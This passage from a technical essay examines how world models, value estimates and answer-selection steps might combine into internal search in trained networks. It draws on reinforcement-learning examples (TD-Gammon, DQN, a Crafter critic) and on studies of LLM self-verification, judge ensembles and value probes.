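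Real networks are far too small to store such a table, so a network that handles deep goals probably computes some of what it needs. That computation might still be closer to the grandmaster's memorized replies than to a simulator. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

Even a model that runs may be accurate only in places. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose actions from only the current state and the goal. They prove that, for any δ below 1, every imperfect agent of this kind violates the regret condition at some depth. Increasing the depth therefore can't make the model recovered from such an agent arbitrarily accurate. They instead check one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition.

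They tried this in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write on the paper. They had built the agent's model from random walks and found its routes with a standard search algorithm, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would create such a model. It does illustrate how badly a search can fail where its model is wrong.

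A world model that developed to support a policy would probably be most accurate for actions the policy usually takes. A search also needs predictions for actions the policy avoids. The model might therefore need further training before the first search to use it could improve on the policy.

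## The evaluator: value estimates that guide action without lookahead

It is easier to show that an evaluator is useful before any search exists than to show the same for a world model. Engineers have built systems that choose actions by comparing value estimates, without predicting where the actions would lead. They have also built many systems that use an evaluator only during training.

### Learning a value from the next value

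One way to estimate the value of a state is to start there many times, wait for the end each time and average the returns. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, instead updates the estimate after every step, using the estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state the system actually reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is the step size. The term in brackets, the TD error, is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one made a step later.

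Suppose the cleaning robot's estimate is 0.5 for the junction and 0.81 for the hall. It goes ahead, receives no reward and arrives in the hall. With γ = 0.9, the better-informed estimate for the junction is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729, so the TD error is 0.229. With α = 0.1, the junction's estimate rises to 0.523. If the robot keeps going ahead, the estimate approaches 0.729, the correct value for a place three steps from the dock. The robot never has to predict that it will arrive in the hall, because it goes there and the environment supplies s′.

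TD learning captures some information about which states follow which. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight recorded runs in a 2018 textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning*. Seven runs start in state B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The eighth starts in state A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with no reward. Averaging the returns gives B a value of 0.75 and A a value of 0, because A's only return was 0. TD learning, repeated over the same runs until the estimates stop changing, gives A a value of 0.75 because A led to B.

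Estimating all the transition probabilities from the records and calculating the values from that model would give the same answer. Sutton and Barto explain that this holds generally when a table stores the values. With n states, the model could need about n² numbers, while TD learning stores only n.

### State values and action values

The search formula V(f(s, a)) uses state values, so it can't choose an action without a model that looks at least one step ahead. An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A system that has learned Q can choose without any model:

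choose the action a that maximizes Q(s, a)

At the junction, Q is 0.48 for left, 0.73 for ahead and 0 for right. A robot that has lost its world model can still compare these numbers and choose to move ahead. It compares candidates without predicting their outcomes, so this isn't internal search.

However, like the stored rule "go ahead", the stored Q stays the same when the hall is blocked, until experience lowers it. The robot must also learn three numbers at the junction instead of one.

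Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, learns action values with a similar update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. In 2015 DeepMind used this rule to train DQN, a network that played Atari games. DQN took the last four frames of the screen as input and output one number for each of up to 18 possible actions. It usually took the action with the largest number, but sometimes took a random one to explore.

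DeepMind trained a fresh copy of DQN on each of 49 games, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. DQN outscored a professional human games tester on 22 of them and reached at least 75 percent of the tester's score on 29. Sutton and Barto point out that learning state values instead of action values would have required the next state for every possible action, from either the game emulator or a learned model. DQN did no better than random play on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Sutton and Barto say requires deep planning.

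An evaluator can be very useful without a world model. DQN's evaluator still needed a selection step, which the engineers wrote themselves.

### Critics

Many systems have a separate policy, the actor, and use the evaluator, called the critic, only to train it. The critic mainly reduces noise in that training.

The simplest policy training makes each action the system tries more likely in proportion to the return that follows. Suppose a policy chooses between actions X and Y with equal probability. X leads to a return of 100 and Y to 102. Because both returns are positive, trying X pushes the policy toward X by 50, and trying Y pushes it toward Y by 51. Each push is the return times one half, which is the slope of the log-probability at even odds. The average push is only 0.5 toward Y, so it takes many trials for the policy to shift reliably toward Y.

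A critic that values the state at 101 removes this problem. Training subtracts 101 from each return, leaving −1 for X and +1 for Y. Trying either action now pushes the policy toward Y with a strength of 0.5, which is the same average push as before but without the noise.

The quantity that remains after the subtraction is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice:

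A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A critic that has learned only V can estimate the advantage from the TD error:

A(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the junction's value under the current policy is 0.6, going ahead has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.6, or about 0.13, and going left has one of about −0.12. A common refinement adds up the TD errors δ from later steps as well:

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

When λ is 0, the estimate depends heavily on the critic's value for the next state. When λ is 1, it equals the actual return minus V(s), which is noisier but less affected by the critic's errors.

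A critic of this kind needs neither a world model nor a selection step, because the environment supplies the next state and the critic never compares candidate actions. After training, an engineer could delete the critic without changing how the policy acts. Such a critic contradicts the irreducibility argument's premise that an evaluator helps only when the other two parts already work.

The critic is useful because engineers put it into the training procedure and gave it a loss of its own. If it is a separate network, a search that developed inside the policy couldn't call it. If the two share layers, the policy has access to at least some of the features from which the critic computes value. A network that only learns to predict text has no critic at all, so any evaluator inside it must have developed for some other reason. (Networks can also represent values that don't steer their actions.)

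### From one move to several in backgammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an evaluator that learned to play backgammon well by playing against itself. The network estimated the expected result from a board position. On each turn, the program listed every legal move for its dice roll (about 20 on average), worked out the resulting positions, and played the move that led to the highest-scoring one.

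Backgammon programmers describe this as play without lookahead, but it uses V, so it needs a one-step model. The rules of the game provided one, so the network didn't have to learn what its moves do. Ordinary code compared the values of the resulting positions. TD-Gammon therefore shows how much a better evaluator improves play when the other two parts are simple and already in place.

Training started from random weights, and the first games could last thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned simple rules, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces and protecting its own. At that stage it gave each feature of the board a fixed value regardless of the rest of the position, yet Tesauro reports that it already played better than a typical human beginner. It later learned how each feature's value depends on the rest of the board. The evaluator therefore improved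 play long before it was accurate, and gradual training needs early gains of this kind.

Later versions looked further ahead. For the four or five moves that scored best at first, TD-Gammon 2.0 considered every roll the opponent might get, assumed that the opponent would make the best reply according to the same network, and averaged the results. Sutton and Barto list the matches against leading human players:

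| Version | Lookahead beyond the program's own move | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 300,000 | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | Opponent's reply | 800,000 | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | Opponent's reply | 1,500,000 | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | One move further | 1,500,000 | Won 6 points in 20 games |

These results don't isolate the effect of search, since training also increased between some versions and the matches were short. *PureTD* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison for a modern evaluator, using the same network at three depths. An analysis program rated its errors over 1,000 games at each depth, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 0.80 with no lookahead beyond the program's own move to 0.40 when it considered the opponent's reply, and to 0.29 one move deeper. One rival program scored 1.25 even when it considered the opponent's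 reply, so a good enough evaluator can reduce errors more than an extra move of search.

Another way to search with a fixed evaluator is to play out each candidate move many times with simulated dice. Tesauro and Galperin (1997), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, proposed doing this during live play. According to Sutton and Barto, the method cut the error rate by a factor of four to six and took about 5 to 10 seconds of computation per move.

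TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a good move and a mediocre one. Tesauro explains that the program still chose well because it compared positions only one move apart. These positions were so similar that the network's errors were about the same for all of them and canceled out in the comparison. This cancellation would probably help less in a search that compares the ends of long and very different plans, so an evaluator that is good enough for choosing the next move may not be good enough for deep planning.

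### What a critic learned about its world

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined what a critic learns when its only task is to estimate return. They used PPO, an actor-critic method, to train an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and has to eat, drink and sleep. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. Every episode has a new map.

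The achievements depend on one another. Mining a diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe. To test whether the critic had learned such rules, the team took a state from a recorded episode, edited only one or two details and compared the critic's estimates. In the diamond test, each state had four versions, with the diamond, the pickaxe, both or neither. The critic passed if it gave the highest value to the version with both. The team left out states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe.

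| What the critic had to do | States tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer diamond and iron pickaxe to either one alone or neither | 3,483 | 96% |
| Prefer iron and stone pickaxe to either one alone or neither | 6,567 | 88% |
| Prefer a ripe plant to an unripe one | 1,883 | 99% |
| Value visible water most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82% |
| Value visible cows most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83% |

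Random scores would pass the diamond test 25 percent of the time. But a critic that added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would pass without learning that the two work together. That explanation is less likely here because extra items usually lowered the estimates. The water and food tests are stricter because a fixed bonus for water would be the same whether or not the agent was thirsty.

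Extra items lowered the estimates because the critic had no memory, and its estimates apparently relied on the inventory as a sign of how many rewards the agent had already collected. When the team swapped the inventories of an early and a late moment in the same episode, the late inventory gave a lower value in both scenes in 89 percent of episodes. For the same reason, a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe typically scored lower than one with stone and no pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to mine stone. The critic's estimate is a single number that has to reflect both what the agent can do next and what it has already been rewarded for.

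The critic's estimates also reflected a flaw in the reward. Sixty-nine percent of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, usually when it was about to run out of food, water or energy. Lava ended the episode without a penalty, while starving would have cost health and therefore reward. The critic gave a negative value to 72 percent of the states just before the agent entered lava. The critic had helped train the policy that led the agent into lava, although the policy selects actions without using the critic. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behavior disappeared and the agent improved on the two hardest achievements.

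The team also ran the tests at earlier stages of training. The results for each achievement were noisy until the agent began to succeed at it, and then the critic's pass rate rose. Progress was slow for diamonds, which the agent mined in under 1 percent of episodes after 100 million steps and about 30 percent after 10 billion. The findings come from a single training run, and the diamond, iron and plant tests used states from just before the agent succeeded, where the critic had relevant experience.

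### How separate the evaluator and world model are

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. The critic clearly learned facts about how the environment works, but a search couldn't use it as f, because it doesn't take an action as input and outputs a number rather than a predicted next state.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) work out when action values contain enough information to recover a full world model. Action values for a single goal may not. Suppose the hall and the kitchen are both two steps from the dock. Both have a value of 0.81, so the Q for "ahead" is the same whichever room the robot arrives in. A second goal can distinguish them. If the hall is one step from the front door and the kitchen is five, the Q for reaching the front door will show where "ahead" leads.

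When outcomes depend on chance, each goal g gives one equation for the transition probabilities P:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states, and the probability of each is unknown, so the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, one goal is enough, provided it gives every state a different value. The team's method, P-learning, keeps the agent's action values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until the equations hold.

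Extraction often worked with fewer goals than the theory requires. Letcher and colleagues used only four goals to extract a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to target positions. The model was accurate enough to train new policies for reaching chosen speeds. They also found that better-performing agents tended to yield more accurate models. These guarantees don't cover the Crafter critic because it learned only state values, for one reward function, in an environment with random events.

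As with Richens and colleagues' theorem, the extraction happens outside the agent, so it shows that the information is present but not that the agent can use it to predict ahead. It still undermines the toy model's assumption that the evaluator and the world model have independent strengths, because learning accurate values for many goals requires much of the same knowledge as predicting transitions. If features the evaluator has learned give the world model a head start, search becomes easier to learn. In the toy model, when the evaluator already works and the selection step starts at 0.01, raising the world model's starting strength from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the wait from 4.6 units to 2.9. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how large the head start would be.

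### Values depend on the policy

Most value estimates describe what will happen if the system keeps acting as it did in training. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for falling, and it makes a random move 10 percent of the time. Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the values of the policy it is following, gives low values to the squares along the edge and takes a longer, safer route. These values are right while the agent makes random moves, but they would be too low if it stopped. Q-learning learns the values of the best possible policy, so it takes the short route along the edge and sometimes falls off because of a random move.

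Adding a search changes how the system acts, so values learned under the old policy will no longer be exactly right. But by a standard theorem in reinforcement learning, if the values for a policy are exact, always choosing the action with the highest value is at least as good as that policy in every state. An evaluator trained on a mediocre policy can therefore still help improve on it, and the system can then relearn the values for the better policy.

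The theorem requires exact values for all actions, including those the policy never takes. If a policy always goes ahead at the junction, it gets no experience of going left or right, so its estimates for those actions stay at their initial values or change only through what the network learns from similar cases. Q-learning can learn about a better policy than the one it follows, but even it is guaranteed to reach the right values only if the system keeps trying every action in every state. Tesauro attributes some of TD-Gammon's success to the dice, which forced it into varied positions. In games without dice, self-play can settle into a narrow range of positions and produce a terrible strategy whose value estimates are consistent with one another.

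Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes such errors worse, since an action can rank highest because the evaluator has overrated it. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or continue to a state with many actions, each with a reward that averages −0.1 but varies widely. Some of those actions look good by chance, so Q-learning at first strongly favors continuing. When a search considers unfamiliar actions, this problem has two sources, because the world model may mispredict where the actions lead and the evaluator may never have learned the value of those states.

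## The selection step: what choosing among candidates adds

Every policy has to select an output, whether or not it searches. A network that chooses among actions typically gives each one a score, as DQN did, and a final operation turns the scores into one action. A language model converts its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, then draws a token at random:

P(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T)

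Here z(a) is the score of option a, the sum runs over all the options b, and the temperature T controls how random the draw is. If the cleaning robot used its action values at the junction as scores, with T = 0.1, it would go ahead 92 percent of the time and left 8 percent of the time. A network can also settle the choice internally by mutual inhibition, in which the units for different actions suppress one another until only the strongest stays active. (Training produced weights of this winner-takes-all kind in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.)

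Comparing scores, which is half of the selection step, is therefore useful long before any search exists. Generating candidates is also easy, because repeatedly sampling from a policy that outputs probabilities will produce different ones. But an ordinary policy has no way to hold a candidate back, so it takes the first action it samples, whereas a search compares predicted outcomes before acting.

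When the output is text, it is easy to hold back a proof or program until a judge has assessed it. This needs no world model because the judge scores the text itself. Most measurements of what selection adds therefore come from language models answering questions. In these studies, ordinary code usually collects the answers and makes the final choice, so the results show how much a selection step helps but not how readily training would produce one.

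### The arithmetic of several candidates

Suppose each candidate succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n candidates succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Researchers call this coverage, or pass@n. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, it is 89 percent. A perfect evaluator picks a successful candidate whenever there is one, so search with it also succeeds 89 percent of the time. If the evaluator scores candidates at random, the success rate stays at 20 percent however many candidates there are.

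Real evaluators fall in between. Suppose one accepts 90 percent of good candidates and 10 percent of bad ones, and the system picks at random among those it accepts. (If it accepts none, the system picks any candidate.)

| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | Accepts 90% of good and 10% of bad | Random evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 20% |
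| 10 | 89% | 66% | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 20% |

The imperfect evaluator levels off at 69 percent because more sampling brings in more bad candidates that it accepts by mistake. If it accepts good candidates with probability t and bad ones with probability f, the limit is:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out that when a model rewrites a program until it passes a set of automatic tests, resampling doesn't change the chance that a wrong program passes. They found that this chance was closely related to how often a model's first attempt was right, and concluded that weaker models can't catch up with a sufficiently strong one by resampling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced the relationship on three other sets of programming problems. Stroebl and colleagues also found that when wrong answers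 were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

An evaluator that is barely better than chance already helps. With two candidates, the gain over a single candidate is:

p(1 − p)(t − f)

If the evaluator accepts 55 percent of good candidates and 50 percent of bad ones, success rises from 20 to 20.8 percent. Each further improvement in the evaluator adds a little more, with no threshold. The gain is zero if there is only one candidate or if the evaluator accepts good and bad candidates at the same rate. In this use, the evaluator and the selection step depend on each other, as proponents of the irreducibility argument claim, but neither needs a world model.

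The coverage formula is too optimistic when tasks vary in difficulty. If p is 0.4 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, the average is still 0.2, but ten candidates give only 50 percent coverage. Even so, current models have a lot to gain from extra attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compares one attempt with five on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

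### Defining and measuring the gap

How much of this a model can collect depends on how well it judges answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a formal definition of the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of a generator f on a task. A verifier g, which is an evaluator of finished answers, scores everything that f produces, and a filter discards the answers with low scores. Then:

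gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

If a model gets 60 percent of its answers right, and 70 percent of the answers that survive its own filter are right, the gap is 10 points. Since a strong generator leaves less room for improvement, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. For a question with these figures it would be 10/40, or 0.25. (Their full definition also allows the verifier to give answers more or less weight instead of discarding them.)

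The team sampled 128 answers to each question from several families of models and had models score them. On math problems, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers under nearly every scoring method, although they got some answers right. With the more stable scoring methods, the relative gain from judging grew steadily with the amount of compute used in pretraining. The gain was larger with a larger verifier and smaller with a larger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

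The task mattered at least as much as model size. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles.

| Parameters | Trivia: answers right | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: answers right | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

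Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku and did almost nothing for trivia at any size.

Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained models on answers the models had generated and filtered themselves, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance that a single attempt would succeed rose, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell, perhaps because the models scored rare correct answers as wrong and filtered them out. Training can therefore build much of the benefit of a policy's own evaluator into the policy, after which choosing among its candidates adds little.

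### Early attempts at self-correction

In 2023, a popular idea was to have a model review its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this on two OpenAI models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). In one condition, the model relied on its own judgment. In another, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

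| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews, own judgment | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The second and third answers raised accuracy when the answer key acted as a perfect evaluator. Without it, the models replaced right answers with wrong ones and their accuracy fell. The last column somewhat overstates the models' ability, particularly on the common-sense questions. Those are multiple choice, so being told to try again rules out an option.

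Majority voting, a simpler evaluator, did much better. When GPT-3.5 answered each math question nine times and code picked the most common answer, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 88.2 percent. A debate among copies of the model reached 83.0 percent with the same number of responses. Majority voting needs no judge because it scores answers by how many candidates agree, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

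A poor review might mean that the model can't recognize the error or that it doesn't look for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80 percent of the errors in the user's message and 20 percent of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 75 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent, so the models already had much of the ability to correct their own errors but weren't using it.

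Tsui traces the problem to training data. More than half the answers in ordinary collections of examples contain no word such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a correction, while answers written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Training one model on 5,306 examples of errors and their corrections cut the blind spot by 76 percent. The planted errors may exaggerate the hidden ability, though. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

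### Better judges

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit of filtering across 37 models and nine tasks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the notation above, this equals the limit for unlimited resampling minus p.

Models gained most when a model from a different family judged their answers and least when they judged their own. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the ones they were judging. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from separately reviewing their own work, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with training. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check"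 appeared in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 percent from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for two older families. These counts don't show whether the checks changed any answers, but if they did, the models were doing part of the selection step within a single response.

Combining many judges can help much more than relying on one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and had 33 other models score each answer. Their method, Weaver, weights each judge's score by its estimated reliability. The results are averages over four sets of math, science and general-knowledge questions.

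| How the system picks an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Takes the first answer | 68.4% |
| Asks the model to verify its own answers | 66.9% |
| Takes the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Uses the single top-ranked scoring model | 72.7% |
| Averages ten top-ranked scoring models equally | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect evaluator | 91.9% |

Weaver needs very few labeled answers because the judges' agreement reveals their accuracy. If two judges make independent errors, they both accept an answer with probability:

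p t₁t₂ + (1 − p) f₁f₂

With enough pairs of judges, Weaver can work out each judge's accuracy from how often they accept the same answers, without knowing which answers are right. For example, if half of all answers are right, two judges that err independently and each accept 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones will both accept 41 percent of the time, while two that flip coins will both accept 25 percent. Real judges often share errors, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less.

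They use the term "generation-verification gap" for coverage minus the success rate achieved, so a large gap means that selection is failing, whereas Song and colleagues use it for the gain from selection over a first attempt. If ten candidates give a coverage of 89 percent, a first attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, and selection achieves 50 percent, the gap is 39 points in the first sense and 30 in the second.

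Newer models still choose less accurately than a perfect evaluator would. Buvanesh and colleagues had two small open models choose among 128 of their own answers on math, programming and puzzles. However much computation the models used for judging, their accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks, leveled off about 9 points below coverage.

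To explain the plateau, the team looked at pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If q is the probability that the model ranks the wrong one at least as high, then:

q = q² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which measures how inconsistent the ranking is. Suppose a model misranks three pairs 10, 30 and 80 percent of the time, an average of 40 percent. Averaging many judgments would tend to rank the first two pairs correctly every time and the third incorrectly every time, so the error rate would settle at one in three. In the experiments, more judging made the rankings more consistent, but the models still ranked some wrong answers above correct ones. The team estimates by extrapolation that bias accounts for 91 to 99 percent of the remaining error.

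Comparing answers side by side helps because, as *V1* (2026) notes, a judge that sees one answer at a time has no reference point. Buvanesh and colleagues' method scores answers in random groups of four, and it improved accuracy by up to 7 points over the best earlier method they tested. In a preliminary experiment, judgments from a different model reduced bias.

Extra candidates can also do harm. One method repeatedly gives a model several of its earlier answers and asks it to combine them into new ones. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 answers took about 16 times as much computation and lowered accuracy on programming problems by 6 points. On one problem, some answers tried to call an external tool, which the test didn't allow. Their share of the pool grew from 5.8 percent at the start to 40 percent at the end because the model kept copying the mistake. Discarding the lower-scoring half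 of the pool after every round nearly eliminated such answers and raised accuracy on that problem from 40 to 87 percent.

### When checking is easier than producing

Proposing candidates and testing each one turns any evaluator into a generator. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the difference between judging and producing is therefore the computation this search requires. A 4 × 4 sudoku with ten blanks has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible fillings, but checking one means looking at only four rows, four columns and four boxes. The unsolved P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

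Proofs are also easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that a model producing a proof has to find a whole sequence of steps that leads to the conclusion, while a model checking one only has to test whether each step follows. This advantage shrinks when the judge has to assess an unfinished argument. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes steps that restate the problem or list its constraints, which a step-by-step checker scores highly because they are correct, even though they make no progress. The remedy is to add an estimate of how likely the argument is to reach a correct solution from that point, which is a value function in the sense of the last section.

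A check that is easy in principle may still be hard for a particular network. Sudoku's rules are simple, but only the largest models in Song and colleagues' experiment could use their own judgment on it. The researchers suspect that training data contain plenty of checked math but very little checked sudoku.

Some tasks offer little or no shortcut. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. They put multiplying matrices in the same group, on the grounds that checking a product means computing it again. (A quicker check does exist: multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results. A model would have to know the trick and use it.)

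Even with facts, a model can learn to judge answers before it can produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a nonexistent disease, by training them only on sentences stating the facts. At each stage, the team asked the models to supply the answer and to say whether a proposed answer was correct. In every model family, accuracy at judging answers rose first, sometimes while the models could hardly produce any. The ability to judge also survived further training on unrelated facts better than the ability to produce answers did. So training a network to predict text can give it an evaluator for answers that its policy can't yet produce.

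That evaluator had its own weakness. When the team changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but judged both the old and new answers correct.

These results are compatible with the near-zero gap on trivia, partly because the gap never opens if a model has seen a fact too rarely and closes once it has seen the fact often enough. The two studies also used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements, while Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes, which are likely to be the ones they find most plausible. For basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted 80 percent of true scores and rejected 88 percent of altered ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own errors, which the experiment didn't test, resampling until it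 accepted an answer would raise its accuracy to 87 percent.

Judging can also require generating answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes deciding whether one answer is acceptable from listing every acceptable answer in advance, which requires the judge to think of them all. It also cites a study of software tests in which models were better at writing the check for a program's output than at telling which checks were correct, although judging is usually easier than generating.

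### Values that don't reach the choice

A network may contain a usable evaluation of its options and still choose badly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in three open language models acting as agents: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. One task was to cross a 5 × 5 grid to a goal within 24 steps. The agent could see only the four neighboring cells but kept a record of the cells it had already seen. The other task was to buy a suitable product on a simulated shopping site. The agents often repeated loops of moves. The smallest model did so on 81 percent of the grids and reached the goal on 13 percent.

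The team trained a linear probe to read the value of each option from the model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and training changes only those weights. On the grid, the team calculated the correct values from the shortest path to the goal on the map so far, counting unseen cells as free. For the shopping task, they let the model continue 40 times after each option and averaged the rewards. They then compared the option the probe scored highest with the one the model chose.

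| Task and model | Both right | Probe right, choice wrong | Probe wrong, choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

On the grid, nearly all the bad moves came at moments when the activations contained enough information to identify a better one.

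As with the world models recovered from agents, finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe was trained on correct answers that the model never had, and it may have combined pieces of information that the model keeps separate. Luo and colleagues reduced this worry by looking at places where an obstacle forces a detour. A rule based on straight-line distance to the goal fails there, but the probe still ranked the moves correctly. The activations therefore probably reflect how obstacles affect the route, but the network might use this information for something else or not use it at all.

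To test for an effect on behavior, the team changed the model's activations while it was choosing. Pushing them in the direction the probe uses had little consistent effect. The team then recorded how activations differ between pairs of inputs with different values, such as the same map with one cell free or blocked. Adding a change learned from these pairs shifted the model's preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. The direction a probe uses to read a value therefore isn't necessarily the one that affects the choice.

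Finally, the team used the probe to pick the better option at each step and the learned change to push the model toward it.

| Model | Grid: goal reached, before and after | Shopping: average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

Some of the improvement on the grid may have come from the team's rule of replacing moves into known obstacles or off the map with the probe's best valid move. In both tasks, the probe also compared the options from outside the network, using weights trained on correct values. The experiment therefore shows that connecting value information to the choice improves behavior, and that these models made the connection poorly by themselves. They probably had little or no earlier training on these tasks, so gradient descent would have done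 little to build it. If the values are already present in a usable form, the toy model predicts that training on the task would strengthen the connection quickly. Luo and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed, so their results don't test that prediction.

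## Planning systems that engineers build from separately trained parts

Engineers have built many planners with a learned world model, an evaluator and a selection step. They usually train the parts on different data or toward different targets, then write the code that connects them. Researchers can replace one part without changing the others, which is hard to do inside a single trained network. These planners are also a precedent for joining parts that developed for other purposes, although in their case people connected the parts.

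### A world model trained before the controller

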